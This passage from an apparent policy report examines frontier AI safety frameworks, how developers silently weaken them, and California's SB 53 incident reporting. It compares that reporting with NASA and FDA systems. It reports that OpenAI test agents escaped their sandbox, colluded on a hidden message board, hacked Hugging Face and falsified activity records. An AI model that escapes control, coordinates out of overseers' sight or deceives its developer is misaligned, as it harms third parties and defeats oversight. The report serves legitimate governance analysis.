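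The frameworks contain some precise text. OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic promised to fully reassess a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Stelling and colleagues gave that promise a perfect score for stating how often Anthropic would test.

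Several developers tied their promises to what competitors do. Anthropic reserved the option to lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If one developer lowers its standards under such clauses, the others may lower theirs too, all without breaking their promises.

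The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it manages a third of its risks. They also checked only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for every score.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored a wider range of disclosures, including how companies build and distribute their models. Companies averaged about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. The 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. These large developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry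 safety body, and Wan and colleagues suggest that they want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one.

AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, raised its score on the index from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, so better disclosure is feasible. But companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so it partly measures how much effort a company put into reporting. If the overall decline in scores is real, it supports a legal duty to disclose, because the public pressure that raised scores in 2024 did not keep them up.

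### Do better documents go with safer conduct?

No study has shown that a developer with a better framework behaves more safely. Stelling and colleagues took the documents at face value, and they warn that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, also counted practices outside the frameworks and gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

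Companies may also find it easier to make ambitious promises if they are less likely to have to keep them. Developers outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, for example, scored 90% for promising annual external audits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these developers may face less pressure to carry out what they publish.

In 2025, xAI's actions departed from what it had published. Its draft framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 that July without a model card, where developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4 exceeded cyberattack thresholds in the draft, and that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. Critics have also alleged that OpenAI breached its own frameworks.

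Anthropic offers some evidence, however, that published frameworks influence developers. It credits its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, with preparing it to switch on a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar standards. Anthropic did put the safeguards in place, and they followed a written plan. But the company is assessing its own policy, and the British government was also telling developers in 2023 what such policies should contain. Anthropic might also have built the same safeguards from an unpublished plan.

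To test properly whether frameworks affect developers' conduct, researchers would need a measure of conduct that does not come from the developers. For example, outsiders could repeatedly test how easily users can get around each company's safeguards, before and after its framework changes. With only a dozen developers, it would still be hard to tell whether a good framework made a company careful or was written by a company that was already careful.

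### How much of a revision do developers announce?

A score describes a framework on one day, but developers keep revising their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every retrievable public version of the twelve developers' frameworks and traces individual commitments from one version to the next. It covers twelve revisions and 710 commitments. A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

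Zhu classified each material change by what a reader would learn from the developer's account of the revision alone, such as a changelog, a blog post or a marked-up copy showing every edit. A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Otherwise it is silent. The lenient version of the "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that are silent, and the strict version also includes those partially announced.

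Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 illustrates the measure. Of the 69 commitments Zhu traced from the old version, nine did not materially change, 56 became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, and four became stronger. Anthropic also added 26 new commitments, for a total of 86 material changes.

- Anthropic announced 28 of them. It explained at length, for example, why it no longer promised to pause training on its own if its safeguards fell behind.
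- It partially announced 31. Its blog post gave a schedule for new reports on risk, but it did not mention that Anthropic had dropped the fourfold-compute trigger, part of the promise that had earned a perfect score from Stelling and colleagues.
- It left 27 silent, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

The strict rate is 67% ((31 + 27) / 86), and the lenient rate is 31% (27 / 86). Anthropic's account ran to more than 14,000 words, so even a long explanation can leave out much of what changed.

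Across the eight revisions for which the developer published some account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (April 2025) | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 edition (February 2026) | 21 | 86% | 62% |
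| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 (July 2026) | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020 to 2024 rates. It changed this to acceleration from "historical rates", but its announcement described the definitions as "sharpened". Meta was more open about replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, and stated the change in its changelog.

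The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments Zhu counted. If we include them, weakening accounts for just under half of all material changes. A new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one, but developers have added commitments as well as weakening or removing them.

On the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. The difference nearly disappears on the lenient standard. Developers usually hinted at a weakened commitment but were less likely to make clear that it had become weaker. Zhu draws no conclusion about whether they intended this.

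Anthropic's Claude first coded all 710 commitments in the study, and Zhu individually checked 244 of them. Zhu then had Claude repeat the coding three times and re-examined every commitment for which any run gave a different result. No one except Zhu coded the material by hand, and Claude coded its own developer's documents along with those of competitors.

The coders agreed well on whether a change was material. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they agreed less on whether the developer had announced a change. They scored about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The re-examination cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is safer to cite. It still depends on how finely one divides a document, and falls to 49% when each section counts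 as one unit.

The EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can satisfy both this rule and SB 53's duty to justify changes without telling readers which commitments changed. Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty", under which a developer would list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text.

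Anthropic already publishes redlines for many of its smaller revisions. The redline for its update from version 3.0 to 3.1 marked all five material changes, while the written summaries alone identified only three under the strict standard. Anthropic did not state the direction of the other two changes in writing. Readers can also miss an important edit among the trivial ones in a redline, so Zhu wants developers to label the changes that matter.

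A duty to list material changes would suit a regulator with few specialists, since checking the list against the old and new versions takes little technical knowledge. The EU AI Office could start now, since companies that signed the Code must send it each update within five business days. Developers would still initially decide which changes were material, and they could weaken any commitment as long as they listed the change.

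### Did the law change the documents?

Zhu compared revisions made before and after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones. Eight revisions by different companies are not enough to establish what the law caused, but there is no sign that requiring companies to publish a justification made revisions easier to follow.

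Zhu found no explanation of xAI's June 2026 revision, which contained 44 material changes. Zhu may have missed the published justification that SB 53 requires, or xAI may dispute that the changes were "material", a term the statute does not define.

In the same revision, xAI dropped its promise to deploy a system only if its "dishonesty rate" was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The new version refers instead to "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a "margin of security", legal language that resembles the EU Code's. A model could lie almost half the time and still meet the old limit, but an outsider could run the test and check whether it did.

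Microsoft seems to have replaced a voluntary promise with a weaker legal minimum. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve, explaining in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU Code both require a review at least once a year, but they allow companies to review more often.

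Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently. Each kept its existing framework and wrote a second one for the law.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. The company said this framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary statement of best practice. Stelling and colleagues had both documents available but chose to score the older policy because it was "more comprehensive".

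Anthropic's wording on security shows the difference. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected its audits to include a "sampling-based" check of whether its controls worked, and periodic independent attacks by "industry-renowned" experts. Version 3.0 dropped this passage. Zhu found the nearest surviving text in the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic could have abandoned the older plan without breaking a promise. The newer text is a firm statement, but almost any schedule could count as "regularly".

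The compliance framework's changelog has the same weakness. In March 2026 Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Almost any developer could give that reason for almost any revision. When Zhu looked for the three earlier versions, Anthropic had removed them from the site, so readers could not check what had changed.

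OpenAI published its second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 and designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". The company names it as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it prepares for the EU. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

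OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is broader in some ways than its older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework uses California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers the manipulation of public opinion, although OpenAI calls its approach to this "exploratory". The new framework is specific about some capabilities. It has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons, the second of which resembles the Preparedness Framework's "High" threshold, and OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021.

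OpenAI is much vaguer about what it will do when a model reaches one of these tiers. In two paragraphs on safety mitigations, it uses "appropriate" four times. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels until further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" when a model reaches its highest threshold without adequate safeguards, but the passages on tiers and mitigations in the newer document contain no such promise.

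A company could use borrowed text to pass much of the check on its framework's form. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has released a sample framework, based mainly on the EU Code, with example language and blanks. There is no evidence that a large developer copied it. Shared headings would also make frameworks easier to compare.

SB 53 seems to have led two of the leading developers to write a second document, and each is less specific than the developer's voluntary policy where a promise of specific action would matter most. One reasonable argument for keeping the documents separate is that a developer can include ambitious goals in a voluntary policy that its lawyers would remove from an enforceable one.

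The more demanding promises may be unenforceable. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their official frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each given that status to the newer document. The Attorney General could argue that OpenAI's older promises also count, because OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices. The law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers both documents, but it is harder to show that a promise was misleading when the company made it than to show that the company broke it.

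### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause?

Anthropic made its best-known safety promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their deployment, or both, whenever it could not meet its own safety procedures. Publishing the promise did not stop Anthropic from weakening it, first in 2024 and more substantially in 2026.

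Zhu matched the original pledge to a passage in the October 2024 version, under which Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately provide the safeguards a model needed. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. In its changelog, Anthropic wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 did keep part of the pledge, since it still required Anthropic to pause training until it had the security that a sufficiently capable model needed. Another coder might therefore have judged the 2024 change less harshly.

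The February 2026 version removed that requirement. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment as needed in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the delay lasts for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are worse.

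Anthropic defended the change as a response to competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is plausible in a close race, but the change makes the promise much harder to check. Under the old promise, an investigator could have established whether Anthropic trained a model before its security was ready. To enforce the new one, the investigator would also have to know how advanced competitors' unreleased models were and what Anthropic believed about them.

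Because Anthropic published its policy, employees, customers and legislators could compare the old promise with the new one and judge the reasons for the change. Stelling and colleagues contrasted Anthropic's long public explanation with the unexplained changes they found at xAI and Google DeepMind. But these readers had no vote on the change. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

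Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' dangers and safeguards, including why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. An outside reviewer must examine the full report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that matters to the assessment. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. It will also commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures, but this review excludes "substantive outcomes".

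Anthropic will grade itself on the "public goals" in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, but it describes them as "not hard commitments". It keeps a dated list of changes to these goals, with its reasons. Readers can now follow Anthropic's plans more closely than before, even though the company has bound itself to less.

SB 53 would have made little difference even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework. In December 2025, Anthropic praised the law for preventing developers from "quietly" abandoning transparency practices. Anthropic abandoned the pledge publicly, with a fuller explanation than SB 53 requires. Even if the pledge had been legally binding, Anthropic could have revised it first and avoided any penalty for breaking it.

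## What becomes of incident reports when the agency receiving them has few specialists?

Developers can rewrite their frameworks when a promise becomes inconvenient, but incident reports should be harder for them to control because they record past events. Officials also need less expertise to see that a model broke into another company's computers than to judge whether a safeguard is adequate. This helps only if they receive a report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report it.

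### What is an incident report for?

Officials can use an incident report to respond to an emergency, to establish who was to blame, or to help others avoid the same failure.

In an emergency, officials need to know within hours what is happening, who is in danger and who can stop it. If a developer discovers that its agents have entered a hospital's network, a duty officer can warn the hospital without knowing how the model works, as long as the report arrives in time and names the hospital. OES does similar work every day, so its shortage of AI specialists matters least in emergencies.

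Establishing blame takes longer. Investigators have to find out when staff noticed the problem, what they told their managers, and whether the company followed its own framework. Lawyers can do most of this if they can demand records. OES has no such power, so for this purpose a report mainly helps the Attorney General decide where to look.

Learning from incidents requires the most expertise. An analyst has to work out why the safeguards failed, whether the same failure could happen at another company, and whether several minor events share a cause. This requires detailed accounts of many incidents, including those that hurt nobody.

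These purposes can conflict. A developer that expects a penalty will disclose as little as the law allows, leaving analysts without enough detail. Confidentiality may persuade the developer to disclose more, but then other companies with the same problem may never learn of the incident. SB 53 uses one short form for all three purposes.

### How a report moves through OES

The developer first decides whether an event qualifies. If it does, the developer files a report through a secure portal that Cal OES runs for both companies and the public. The reporting section of the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, does not require the form to ask for the name of the model or the victim, the cause, or whether the danger is over. Cal OES could add such questions. A developer that learns more later may amend its report, but the law does not require it to.

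The 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which favors companies that monitor their models badly. If agents break into a server on March 1 and the developer notices on May 1, its report is due on May 16, 76 days after the break-in. A developer that never notices has no deadline. The 24-hour deadline for imminent threats to life also runs from discovery.

The statute does not specify what OES's review of a report involves or how long it may take, and OES does not have to reply. Someone must also sort the reports by urgency and decide who else should see them. In November 2026, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others still listed this triage among the choices California faced at the start of implementation.

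In August 2026, the California Governor's Office announced a program to help state agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure use AI to detect and respond to cyberattacks. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told legislators that the program sits within the OES cybersecurity center that runs the portal, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The program should help OES triage reports about hacking, but it will do little to help with a report that a model has deceived its developer.

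Before OES forwards a report to lawmakers or other agencies, it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The list of permitted recipients does not include the victims, other AI developers or foreign governments. The law also exempts the reports from public records requests, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them.

From 2027, OES must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it reviews. There are so few frontier developers that it will be hard to make the summary both anonymous and useful. If OES reviewed two incidents in a year, any real description would probably identify the companies, but giving only the number of incidents would not help readers.

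In August 2026, OES's public page had no count of reports received and no guidance on which events qualify. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether no qualifying incidents had occurred or developers had failed to report them. At a hearing that month, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

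### Who learned of the Hugging Face attack, and when?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safeguards switched off. The tests used agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task with little supervision. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI explained the break-in by saying the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

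OpenAI had some warning. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. California sued OpenAI in November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* dates the agents' recorded activity to July 9–13.

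Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and announced on July 16 that an AI-driven attacker had breached its systems. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing days after Hugging Face had ended it, and then published a statement. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A reporting duty like SB 53's depends on the developer knowing about an incident first, but in this case the victim did. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

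On August 26, OpenAI published a fuller account, and so did METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits it had allowed to investigate. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they communicated secretly, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some also falsified parts of their activity records. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their account was therefore much more useful for learning how the agents behaved than for deciding whether OpenAI was to blame.

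The public learned on November 16 that there had been many more incidents. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed 27 such incidents by then. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed about two-thirds of the incidents.

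CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the attack "one of 80 known incidents". These may not all be similar attacks, because OpenAI's reported admission concerns losses of control, many of which may have harmed nobody. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. No court has tested the state's allegations.

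OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until months afterwards that its agents had gained access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The complaint mentions unauthorized access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and IBTimes UK lists Australian government websites among the incidents in the filing. Such a delay makes it harder to establish what the agents saw, since many organizations delete old access records. SB 53 would not have shortened the delay. Apart from the 24-hour rule for threats to life, it requires developers to report to OES, and foreign governments are not among the bodies to which OES may forward those reports.

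### Did OpenAI have to tell California?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told legislators on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He is clearly right about three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured, and the harm did not come close to the statute's catastrophic scale. Hugging Face said the agents reached only five datasets of customer content.

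The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This is closer, since agents that falsify their activity records seem to fit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) excludes such deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion may not apply, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this sort of evaluation.

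The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state could argue that this condition was met when hundreds of agents attacked a company together and hid their activity from their developer. OpenAI could answer that the agents lacked safeguards that its public models have, and that they were trying to pass a test. A lawyer can identify this disagreement, but resolving it takes someone who understands what the models could do next.

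Snow testified 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, so OES reached its conclusion without the best public evidence on the deception category, the only one that might have applied. OES does not appear to have published its reasoning or a later assessment. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not explain why this attack fell outside the deception category.

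It is also unclear whether OpenAI told OES voluntarily. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them. OES might also have learned something from the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. If OpenAI treated its tests as internal use and assessed their catastrophic risk, it should have sent OES a summary, but outsiders cannot check whether a summary mentioned the signs of trouble in May.

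The Legislature's findings in SB 53 give incident reporting a broader purpose than the law's definition of an incident serves. The Legislature wrote that reporting should keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". It also described incident reporting as a way to monitor AI "post-deployment", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. When Governor Newsom signed the law, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) pointed out that developers would not have to report a hack that injured nobody.

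State officials have since accepted that the definition is too narrow. Newsom asked in September for proposals to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and in November the expert panel he convened recommended wider reporting, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026). In August, OpenAI had already asked for a stronger SB 53, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

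A report to OES in July would have done little to help with the emergency, since Hugging Face had already stopped the attack. It might have helped establish blame by giving the Attorney General an early written account to compare with later ones. But other companies would have learned less from a confidential report than from the public disclosure. Guru told legislators that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which a mistake had connected a test to the internet and its models had entered the systems of real organizations. It might not have looked if OpenAI had reported its attack only to OES.

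### How aviation learns from near misses

Airlines once had the same problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA.

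The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 because it had aviation experts but no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System still receives about 100,000 voluntary reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

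At least two analysts read each report. Most are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, so they can recognize when an apparently minor mistake was nearly a disaster. They may call the person who filed the report to ask for details. NASA then removes identifying information and publishes a selection of the reports in a searchable database. If a hazard needs quick attention, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

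People who report also get some legal protection. The FAA generally will not fine a pilot or suspend a license over an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has no other recent violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, which NASA refers to the agencies that investigate them. As a result, the FAA and NASA can collect candid accounts of ordinary mistakes without excusing the worst conduct.

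SB 53 has no such separation. OES may send a report to the Attorney General, who can seek penalties, so a cautious lawyer will advise a developer to read the definition narrowly. But extending NASA's protection to companies could give immunity to the conduct that the state most needs to investigate. A pilot who reports a mistake is usually admitting to a lapse of a few minutes, whereas a developer may be describing the result of months of decisions by its managers.

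Researchers and engineers inside AI companies are a closer match for the pilots who report to NASA. An engineer who notices that a test environment was briefly open to the internet could tell an outside analyst without accusing the company of breaking the law. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover violations and substantial dangers to the public, so an ordinary near miss may not qualify. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation because only a few people may have worked on a given test.

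It is hard to show how much NASA's system has improved safety, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Analysts also can't use it to calculate how often a mistake happens, because people choose whether to report. The system is useful because a knowledgeable reader can recognize hazards from a few good accounts, and no one could expect more than that from AI incident reports.

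### The medical-device reports that doctors could not see

Medical-device reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) resemble SB 53's more closely, because manufacturers must report problems with their own products. They must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as any malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five working days when the danger calls for urgent action.

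Under a rule like that, OpenAI would have had to consider what its agents might do if they escaped again. Agents that could break into Hugging Face might also be able to break into a hospital's systems. The answer would still depend on judgment, but the duty could apply before anyone was hurt.

A legal duty to report does not ensure that reports arrive. In 1986, two years after the FDA's mandatory reporting rule took effect, Congress's auditors found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the agency. A lack of reports to OES would be similarly weak evidence that AI models were operating safely.

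The FDA now receives more than two million medical device reports a year, too many for its doctors and engineers to study each one closely. Starting in the late 1990s, the agency let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of familiar problems instead of individual reports. This was reasonable, since a reviewer learns little from the thousandth report of the same fault. But the FDA left these summaries out of the public database that doctors and researchers used to check whether a device was safe.

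In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported that companies had sent at least 1.1 million incidents through this channel since 2016. The clearest example was surgical staplers, which close wounds inside the body. For 2016, the FDA's hidden database contained nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions, while the public one that surgeons could search contained 84, fewer than one in a hundred of the total.

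The FDA ended the program and released the old records later in 2019. In 2021, it moved these staplers into a stricter regulatory class. The agency had the reports throughout, so having specialists was not enough to make it act quickly. Publicity seems to have mattered, although the FDA was already reviewing the safety of staplers when Jewett's article appeared.

| | SB 53 reports to OES | NASA aviation reports | FDA device reports |
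|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers; the public may also report | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and crew | Manufacturers and hospitals |
| Events without injury | Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than $1 billion in property damage; some cases of deception by a model | Any safety concern | Malfunctions that could kill or seriously injure if repeated |
| Who reads them | OES, with two posts proposed for both AI reporting channels | At least two aviation experts per report | FDA staff, including doctors and engineers |
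| What outsiders can see | A yearly anonymized summary, from 2027 | A selection of reports without names | Individual reports in a public database |
| Reports a year | Not published | About 100,000 | More than 2 million |

The FDA could have found the stapler problem in its own records, but OES has fewer specialists to look for such a pattern, and its confidentiality rules prevent outside experts from looking. Publishing every AI incident in full would be risky because some reports would explain how to defeat a safeguard. NASA and the FDA remove sensitive details before they publish individual reports, and OES could do the same if the Legislature let it publish more than a yearly aggregate.

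The main obstacle would be the reports' lack of detail rather than their number. If OpenAI had reported 80 losses of control and each report took half a day to read, one analyst could finish them in eight weeks. But the analyst could not tell from a date and a short description whether the 80 incidents were separate mistakes or had a common cause, and neither could an expert without the developer's logs.

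## Can journalists, researchers and civil society do the checking?

Outsiders are good at noticing when a developer hasn't kept its written commitments, which takes patience more than technical skill. In September 2026, a small nonprofit called the Midas Project pointed out that three of OpenAI's system cards lacked risk ratings the company had committed to assign. Outsiders do much worse when a check depends on facts that only the developer has. Even a correct complaint achieves little unless someone with legal power takes it up.

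### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for Congress to supervise federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of an agency's work to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights to spot violations, then waits for them to complain.

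McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators were sensible to prefer alarms, in reply to scholars who had accused Congress of neglecting its duties because it patrolled so little. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time examining conduct that bothers nobody, and they miss whatever falls outside their sample. With alarms, the people who complain do most of the searching. They added that laws are often so vague that it is hard to tell whether anyone has violated them until somebody objects.

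SB 53 relies mostly on people outside the government to notice problems. Developers publish documents that anyone can read, employees can report violations, and members of the public can file incident reports with the state. No California agency has to inspect a developer or test a sample of its claims. This suits a state with few specialists, because it doesn't have to pay anyone to study a system card until someone else has found a problem. The EU AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, so it could check developers routinely without waiting for a report.

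The theory fits AI imperfectly. A farmer who wrongly loses a subsidy notices at once, but the future victims of an AI catastrophe have nothing to complain about yet. SB 53 also doesn't let people who complain seek its penalties themselves. California therefore depends on people who read the documents for other reasons, such as reporters doing their jobs or watchdog groups pursuing their missions.

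### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed phrase

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to rate High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for extra safeguards at that level, in case a model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). Midas treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding because OpenAI had not yet published its separate framework for the law.

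OpenAI replied that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. According to OpenAI, its tests and Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But the company acknowledged that it has no definitive test for this ability and relies on substitutes.

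Midas argued that OpenAI therefore could not prove its case, especially since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

Midas was checking for consistency. If it read the framework correctly, a lawyer could settle the matter. OpenAI had announced the High rating itself, so an investigator would only have to find out whether the safeguards were in place. If OpenAI read the framework correctly, someone would also have to measure the model's autonomy, a truth check that OpenAI itself cannot do definitively. One ambiguous phrase had therefore added a technical question to a legal one. OpenAI also explained the rule in the same document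 that reported its compliance, so readers could not tell whether the company had always understood the rule that way.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state has announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. That was a fair question about those models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, but the attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

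Johnston, Calvin and others also argued that the attack seemed to meet the framework's highest threshold, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that OpenAI could dispute this. The threshold requires a model to exploit unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold.

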